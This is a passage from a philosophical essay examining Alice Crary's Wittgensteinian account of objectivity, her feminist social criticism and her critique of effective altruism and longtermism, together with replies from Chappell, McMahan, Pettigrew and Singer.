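Crary discusses a memoir by Jessica Pierce about looking after an old dog with cancer and some dementia. Crary thinks the memoir reveals something real about the dog, because it helps us understand why people find this kind of care deeply satisfying. Hacker-Wright describes a reader who considers such care a waste of time and resources, and who may find the memoir a "sentimental screed" that rationalises a bad practice. As in *Beyond Moral Judgment*, Crary's test is whether a perspective helps us make sense of things. Hacker-Wright objects that Pierce's perspective is part of the practice it is supposed to explain. The unsympathetic reader can also make sense of the practice, by saying that people get attached to their pets and find it hard to let go.

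The evidence comes from literature, which adds to the difficulty. Bäckström points out that a novelist can explore a distorted point of view and still write a very good novel, whereas a scientist who gets the facts wrong has failed as a scientist. Crary accepts that she has to show in each case that an author's perspective can be trusted. Even then, two people may both see an animal clearly and act differently. Hämäläinen recalls farming families who took delight in their lambs and learned to do their share of the slaughter. Crary replied that three of her seven chapters deal with practical disputes, such as whether we should eat animals or experiment on them. That answers the complaint that she avoids such questions, but she doesn't say how to choose between two well-developed sensibilities.

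*Flowers for Algernon* suggests a better test than the one Crary states. After his operation, Charlie can explain why he used to mistake mockery for friendship, but before it he couldn't have explained his later anger. If people with one perspective can explain another perspective and what it missed, we have some reason to prefer theirs. The test doesn't settle every dispute. It isn't obvious, for example, that a vegan can explain the farming family's perspective any better than they can explain hers.

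### From single lives to social practices

People, unlike dogs, can tell an observer that she has misunderstood them. Bäckström thinks *Inside Ethics* neglects this because it treats moral thinking about people as observing them, when much of it is listening to them and negotiating with them. This objection has less force against Crary's work on society, which relies heavily on what people say about how they are treated.

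Peter Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) extends Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to the study of society. Winch argued that we can't tell what people are doing from their movements alone. Someone who puts a cross on a slip of paper is voting only if her society holds elections and she has some grasp of what they are. To decide whether two people are doing the same thing, a social scientist needs a standard of sameness, as does Wittgenstein's pupil learning to continue a number series, and she has to learn it from the people she studies. Winch mentions two men at prayer in the Gospel of Luke, one of whom thanks God that he is better than others while the other begs for mercy. Whether they are doing the same thing depends on what prayer is, which is a religious question. Since social practices are made up of actions like these, we can understand a practice only through its norms.

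In her article on Wittgenstein and the Frankfurt School, Crary adapts Winch's argument to defend social criticism that works by changing our sense of what is important. But she needs more than his argument provides. An anthropologist can learn the norms of a caste system well enough to say who will refuse food from whom, and still think the system vile. Like the trapper, the anthropologist understands what matters to people without sharing their concern. Winch's argument rules out describing a society purely in terms of bodily movements, but it doesn't show that we need ethical commitments of our own to see what is wrong with that society.

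### What experience of injustice reveals

Writers such as bell hooks argued that feminism must be politically radical because sexism is bound up with racism and class. In *The methodological is political*, Crary (2018) adds that feminism must also be radical in method. She rejects the abstraction requirement, which she here calls the neutral conception of reason. In her view, the perspectives that people acquire by living with injustice can reveal real features of society that supposedly neutral observers miss.

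Crary's main opponent is Miranda Fricker, whose book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes how a gap in shared concepts can keep people from making sense of their own experience. Fricker's central example is unwanted sexual attention at work before feminists introduced the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s. On Crary's reading, Fricker thinks such a gap closes when people clear away prejudice and reach a more neutral view. Crary objects that this doesn't explain why "harassment" was the right word.

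Crary had already used the example of sexual harassment in *Beyond Moral Judgment*, and here she takes her explanation from Catharine MacKinnon's 1979 book on the subject. In one of MacKinnon's cases, a supervisor regularly tells an employee that he desires her, touches her, comments on her clothes and implies that she is "loose". MacKinnon asks readers to consider his behaviour alongside women's position at work. The employee probably has less money than a man would, so she can less afford to lose her job, and people are less likely to believe her if she complains. In these circumstances, the supervisor's attention is a threat, which is why Crary thinks the term "sexual harassment" fits. She cites Jean Grimshaw, who said that the new term both condemns the behaviour as coercive and describes it, by likening a secretary's experience to that of young black people whom the police harass.

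A defender of neutrality could repeat that statistics are enough, since anyone with figures on wages, dismissals and rejected complaints could work out that a woman takes a risk when she refuses her boss. This is a good reply, and it shows that MacKinnon's case supports the need for social knowledge better than the need for feeling. But nobody collects figures on a problem they regard as a minor annoyance, and women established that there was something to count by comparing their experiences. The defender may say that this concerns only how people discovered the problem, and that a neutral observer can now confirm it. Crary would deny that discovery and confirmation can be separated so neatly, because we need a sense of which similarities matter to see that the supervisor is more like a bullying policeman than a tiresome colleague. If she is right, someone who assesses a social movement by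 effects chosen in advance may miss what the movement has revealed. This idea underlies her composite critique of EA.

Crary doesn't claim that victims are always right. She agrees with critics of early feminist standpoint theory that women don't all share a single standpoint, and she says we should take on the perspectives of oppressed people "where appropriate". This qualification raises the problem of rival perspectives again, because a supervisor who feels that feminists have wronged him is also speaking from experience. To explain why his perspective deserves less trust, Crary would presumably cite the inequalities that MacKinnon documents, and so use some of the same statistics as the defender of neutrality.

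### How this differs from relativism

Crary holds that we may need a particular perspective to see that a moral judgment is true, whereas a relativist holds that its truth depends on a perspective. She illustrates the difference with Daniel Holtzclaw, a former Oklahoma City police officer who sought out and sexually assaulted poor black women with criminal records or legal troubles. In 2015 a jury convicted him of crimes against eight women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argues that to grasp the gravity of such crimes, we need to know how racism and sexism combine to make black women easier to attack and harder to believe. If we agree that Holtzclaw's choice of victims made his actions especially vile, a relativist would have us add that this is how things look from within our culture. Crary sees no reason to add that qualification, since she thinks that anyone, in any culture, who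 fails to see that his choice of victims made his actions worse is missing something.

Some of Wittgenstein's admirers have read him as a relativist. His friend Norman Malcolm took him to hold that established practices determine what we can meaningfully say, which suggests that outsiders have no rational way to criticise a practice. In their short book *The Political Wittgenstein* (2026), Crary and Joel de Lara oppose both this reading and the view that Wittgenstein's philosophy is politically conservative. They rely partly on the lesson Crary drew from the number series.

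We can reject relativism and still not know which social changes are improvements. Crary's article on the Frankfurt School discusses two philosophers, Axel Honneth and Rahel Jaeggi, who regard social practices as attempts to solve problems. For them, a change is progress if people learn from it and overcome something that had kept them from understanding their situation. The concept of sexual harassment is a good example, because it allowed women to explain why they had put up with so much, just as Charlie can explain his earlier trust. Crary admits that such accounts illustrate her wider conception of rationality but are not a defense of it against its most stubborn critics.

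Hacker-Wright had wondered why *Inside Ethics* didn't address whether the narrower conception of objectivity serves an ideological purpose. Crary addresses this question in a talk whose abstract the University of Michigan posted as *Objectivity's Politics*. She suggests that merit may not be the main reason philosophers accept the usual views of objectivity, and points to social theorists who find those views built into the basic structures of capitalism. If so, rethinking objectivity could be an act of political resistance. But people can hold a correct view for bad reasons, so explaining why philosophers accept these views couldn't replace her arguments about rules and perception.

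## The case against calculating the most good

In her 2021 essay "Against 'Effective Altruism'", Crary relies mainly on philosophers who worked in Oxford during and after the Second World War, and doesn't repeat her arguments about rules and perception. These philosophers rejected assumptions that EA's founders later absorbed in Oxford.

### Oxford in the text, Wittgenstein in the notes

Crary names three of these philosophers in the main text: G. E. M. Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. They doubted the assumption, common among their colleagues, that our feelings and attachments always obscure the world. As she summarizes them, they allowed for evaluative concepts that pick out objective patterns visible only from a non-neutral standpoint. She attributes this view to them, though it is very close to her own wider conception of objectivity. A note cites papers by all three, including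 Foot's "Moral Arguments" (1958), and names Diamond and McDowell among those who continued the tradition.

Wittgenstein and Austin appear only in the notes, as does Crary's 2019 article "Objectivity", which she cites to support the claim that abstract conceptions of reason have organised research in philosophy for more than half a century. She doesn't mention her two books.

In the essay, Crary says it is "by no means obvious" that supporters of abstract conceptions of reason have the better arguments, but she does not try to prove that these conceptions are mistaken. She says effective altruists should care about the dispute because their whole idea of morality depends on it.

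### Foot on benevolence

What Crary calls the philosophical critique is an attack on the idea of "the most good". Its main steps are these:

1. Values belong to the world, but they show themselves only to a developed sensibility.
2. To act rightly is to respond aptly to the circumstances, which takes such a sensibility.
3. Some circumstances call for benevolence, which aims at other people's well-being. Others call for different ends, such as giving people what they are owed, and these can conflict with benevolence.
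4. The well-being of others is therefore one end within morality. It isn't a standard outside morality by which to judge every action.
5. So there is no single measure of "most good" for ranking everything we might do.

The fourth step comes from Foot's article "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985). Suppose an employer owes her cleaner £1,000 in wages and could send the money to a malaria charity instead. A consequentialist may well tell her to pay the cleaner. But if well-being is all that has value, and the donation would have produced more of it overall, he has to add that paying made things turn out worse. Foot denies that we have any such overall standard for judging outcomes. We want the malaria patients to do well because we are benevolent, and in her words we have "found this end within morality, forming part of it". Crary says that when justice requires the employer to pay, the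 result of paying is morally best, even though the charity goes without the donation.

A consequentialist could accept that only someone with a developed sensibility can recognise values, and still rank outcomes. McMahan, Chappell and Pettigrew, the defenders of EA whose replies appear below, don't make this objection, but it seems a serious one. A wine judge needs a trained palate but can still rank wines. Likewise, someone might need a developed sensibility to see how badly a humiliation hurts a person, and could then compare humiliations and try to prevent the worst. Crary allows that consequentialists can be fairly open about what counts as valuable, but thinks they assume that anyone can recognise it from a neutral standpoint. Many do, but consequentialism is a view about what makes actions right and includes no claim about who can recognise value.

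Responding aptly to circumstances doesn't exclude counting either, because numbers can be among the circumstances. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell, 2023) discusses a remark by the head of Oxfam GB that a charity shouldn't work only where schooling is cheap, since that would abandon the children of South Sudan. Chappell imagines that the same money could educate 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh, so choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without schooling. A sensitive person might well be moved by this, and a donor who will never meet any of the children has little else to respond to.

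The argument then rests mostly on Foot's denial of an outside standard, which raises a problem that the defenders also overlook. If the employer pays her cleaner and a child dies who would have been saved by the donation, she has reason to be sorry, and she should be glad if someone else donates the money instead. The simplest explanation is that the child's death makes the world worse. Crary can reply that the employer is sorry because she is benevolent as well as just. But then calling the result "morally best" seems to mean only that the employer did the right thing.

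Chappell defends EA by defining it narrowly, as a project of finding the best ways to help others. He calls the philosophy behind it "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". People can first meet their obligations of justice and then pursue the project with what remains. Foot's argument allows this, because Crary grants that it makes sense to speak of good states of affairs within the benevolent pursuit of well-being. An employer who has paid the cleaner her wages and has another £1,000 to give to strangers can reasonably ask which malaria charity would help them most.

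So EA could survive as a method for benevolence alone. The critique is stronger against a list that ranks a malaria charity and a group fighting for unpaid wages by the same measure. Chappell doesn't always limit EA to benevolence. He questions whether justice should come before the needs of the global poor, and he sees much appeal in the view that it is always morally better to help people more. Foot's argument, if it works, counts against that view.

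### The quarrel over Bernard Williams

Many effective altruists have taken the philosophical critique for an older objection that the British philosopher Bernard Williams made in the 1970s. Williams argued that utilitarianism threatens people's integrity. If my projects and attachments matter no more than anyone else's, I have to give them up whenever that would do more good, and Williams thought this would cut me off from what makes my life worth living.

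McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, finds this argument in several hostile reviews, including Srinivasan's, and thinks it proves too much. If having my own life to lead excuses me from saving a stranger, it should also excuse me for killing her if that were equally important to my projects. Most people would answer that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, but McMahan is right that an appeal to my projects doesn't show this.

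Peter Singer faced a choice of this kind when he paid for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. He told an interviewer in 1999 that it was probably not the best use of his money. Carol Adams, one of Crary's co-editors, thinks he was right to pay but wrong to disown his reason for it. Pettigrew, in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, is more sympathetic to Singer's doubts. He puts the average cost of a British nursing home at £800 a week, or about £200,000 over five years. By effective altruists' estimates, that money would prevent the deaths of fifty children. It may have been permissible for Singer to spend the money on his mother, but the figures should make a loving son hesitate.

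Pettigrew suggests that many effective altruists take "the view from everywhere", because they feel for strangers much as other people feel for their families. He also denies that they must give everyone equal weight. A great benefit to a distant stranger can outweigh a small benefit closer to home even if we give the stranger much less weight.

Crary thinks that replies to Williams on integrity miss her objection, though she admits that earlier critics rarely stated it precisely enough to prevent the confusion. She argues that someone who really judged from no point of view couldn't recognise what matters morally, and would rely instead on whatever moral opinions he already held. She is not asking for permission to put one's own life first. Applied to Singer's case, her argument implies that a man who set aside being a son would no longer understand what he owed his mother.

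Pettigrew answers this charge better than McMahan does, because his effective altruists start from sympathy. They still have to compare, and sympathy with both one's mother and fifty unknown children doesn't determine how much weight to give each. Pettigrew says that people who care about everyone who suffers, but can't help them all, need some method for making trade-offs. Crary has shown that the method won't be neutral, but a son with £200,000 still has to decide whom to help.

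### The composite critique

Defenders of EA answer the institutional critique by offering to measure social movements too. Crary's composite critique is meant to show that they can't. She takes Winch's idea that we can understand social actions only through norms, and concludes that nobody can describe a society from a neutral standpoint. Movements for social change also try to alter those norms. The campaign against sexual harassment, for instance, changed what people counted as an injury, and an assessor with a fixed list of injuries would have missed that change. In *Open to Debate* (Crary 2024), her opening statement for a debate with Singer, she says that effective altruists dismiss justice movements as ineffective but "lack the resources" to make that judgment.

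If Crary is right, better data won't solve the problem. On her account, effective altruists favour simple interventions with quick results because judging from a neutral standpoint seems plausible only in those cases. She also cites writers on racism, colonialism and disability who describe the pain of living under "false universals". Their societies look free and equal only from the perspective of an elite, which is treated as neutral.

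In a 2022 blog essay, Crary, Gruen and Adams wrote that EA-style metrics can't quantify historical injustices. Chappell complains that they never say why. He asks why the harms of racism should be beyond estimation when effective altruists make rough estimates of how bad human extinction would be. He adds that anyone who believes the civil rights movement greatly improved society can treat its record as evidence for similar activism today. He then turns the defenders' usual reply into a dilemma for the critics. If systemic change looks like a better bet than the safer options on the total evidence, effective altruists should support it by their own principles, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for thinking it better.

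The dilemma is a good reply to the institutional critique, whose supporters usually believe that political change would help more people. It works less well against Crary, because "a better bet" means a bet with more expected good, and she denies that a movement for justice and a delivery of bed nets can be compared on a single scale. She is consistent, since she also rejects the estimates about extinction. But activists have limited money too, and she gives them little help in choosing between two campaigns that both seem just.

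Singer pressed this point in the 2024 debate, *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?*, by asking what the alternative was to gathering the best available evidence. He described the PlayPump, a merry-go-round that was supposed to pump water while children played on it. Nobody had studied how long children would want to play. When they lost interest, the women who fetched the water had to turn the merry-go-round themselves, which was harder than using an ordinary hand pump.

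Crary replied that she had nothing against randomised trials but that effective altruists understand evidence too narrowly. Her example was a group of women trying to change laws that take away their family's property after a divorce or a husband's death. Singer said that EA would surely support such justice work if someone could show that it succeeds or has some prospect of success. Her example suits his position quite well, because we can count the widows who keep their homes before and after a new law. But these figures wouldn't show whether the neighbours had come to see a house as rightly the widow's. The composite critique is most convincing for campaigns that mainly seek to change attitudes like these.

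Pettigrew thinks radical movements can contribute to EA's own method. Calculating expected value requires listing the ways the future might go, and he thinks effective altruists draw their lists from a few prominent voices and from science fiction. Liberation movements have thought hard about how else people might live, and some have built small communities to try out their ideas. He also sees no principled reason to back long-shot efforts to prevent extinction but not long-shot efforts at revolution. Both are meant to make a hugely valuable outcome slightly more likely, but could make things much worse.

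### Rating animal charities

Crary tests her critique on Animal Charity Evaluators' ratings for 2019, which mostly favoured welfare reforms within industrial farming. The group justified its focus on farmed animals by noting that people kill 3,400 farm animals for every dog or cat put down in a shelter, yet farm animals receive a small fraction of donations. Without disputing the figures, Crary objects that such ratings tend to neglect sanctuaries, activists who oppose the spread of factory farms in the Global South, and vegan groups that work through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods of American cities.

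The ratings fit her theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Assessors with no view about the nature of value might distrust long-range forecasts and prefer campaigns with visible results. If that is a fault, it is the correctable bias that the institutional critique describes. The two groups that aimed at structural change still earned high ratings. One was the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. Crary counts its work as structural, but Weltman writes in *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a review of the collection Crary co-edited, that two of the collection's chapters attack that strategy and the institute itself.

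By 2021 the evaluator had begun to consider diversity in its own staff and in the organisations it assessed. Crary doubted that this would change much while the evaluator kept a framework that excludes views some newcomers would bring. In the 2024 debate, Singer still said that most of the evaluator's recommended charities opposed factory farming, while some worked on plant-based foods or cultivated meat.

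He and Crary also disagreed about whether companies keep their promises to stop using cages. She said they often don't, while he recalled a study that put compliance above 90 per cent. Effective altruists want to settle such disputes about results with data. In much of the collection, Weltman similarly often can't tell whether an author rejects the principle of preferring effective methods or merely disagrees about which ones are effective. He considers Crary's chapter one of the more philosophical, but expects students to struggle with its quick treatment of the norms in social categories.

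Crary's essay has some of this uncertainty too. She concedes that welfare reforms may reduce the pain of many animals and could even hasten the end of industrial farming, though they could also prolong it. An effective altruist could agree with her claim that only people who understand the economic forces behind factory farms have a chance of being "more than accidentally effective".

Pettigrew thinks local knowledge should count for more than it does. Two contributors to the collection explain that campaigns for meat substitutes won't change diets in much of Brazil or in poor American neighbourhoods, because the products cost too much and the shops that sell them are too far away. Residents could have told the campaigners this. But he rejects the stronger claim that such knowledge makes further evidence unnecessary, since the causes at work in a society are often hidden even from the people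 it harms.

### Moral corruption and moral cover

Crary thinks EA thrives, despite what she sees as its weak moral theory, because it works within the economic system that made its donors rich and asks few questions about how they made their money. She calls this "moral corruption", the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's term for distorted ways of thinking that keep people from seeing a problem. People can fall into them in good faith.

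Chappell turns the accusation back on EA's critics, saying that their public attacks give "moral cover" to people who would rather not donate. If critics talk one person out of a career that would have sent an extra $50,000 a year to the best charities, then at about $5,000 per life saved, roughly ten more people will die each year. As a guest questioner on the Open to Debate programme, he asked Crary whether she worried about such effects. She answered that she couldn't accept the question as he put it because it assumed the narrow idea of effectiveness she rejects. This answer is disappointing, because on Foot's account benevolence is part of morality, and people who care about malaria patients have reason to worry if donations to help them fall. Crary did say she wanted a "bigger tent" with room for grassroots work, but when Singer welcomed the idea, she replied that a tent that big would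 no longer be EA.

### Measuring well-being across time

Crary extended the argument to longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, which says in a note that it restates the composite critique. If we can recognise well-being from a neutral standpoint, we can compare it across countries, species and time, so trillions of possible future people may outweigh those alive today. Longtermists therefore argue with other philosophers about whether adding a happy person makes the world better. Crary thinks the question makes no sense in the abstract, and that we should "dissolve not solve" such puzzles. The Royal Institute of Philosophy lists her 2026 article in *Philosophy* as "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI", and Public Seminar (2026) printed part of a lecture she adapted from it. In the lecture she recalls Murdoch's remark of 1961 that there should have been a revolt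 against utilitarianism. She thinks that even John Rawls, who objected to adding up well-being across different people, kept the picture of a world without value, and that utilitarianism returns as long as that picture survives. She also says that because longtermists add up total well-being, they must prefer a vast population with barely tolerable lives to a smaller one that lives well. Chappell answers that longtermists can give extra weight to people who already exist, and that everyone has to balance quantity against quality even within a single life. He adds that if new lives have no value of their own, a future utopia would be no better than a lifeless rock. Crary would presumably dismiss this comparison as another abstract puzzle, but most people who hope that humanity will survive seem to understand it.
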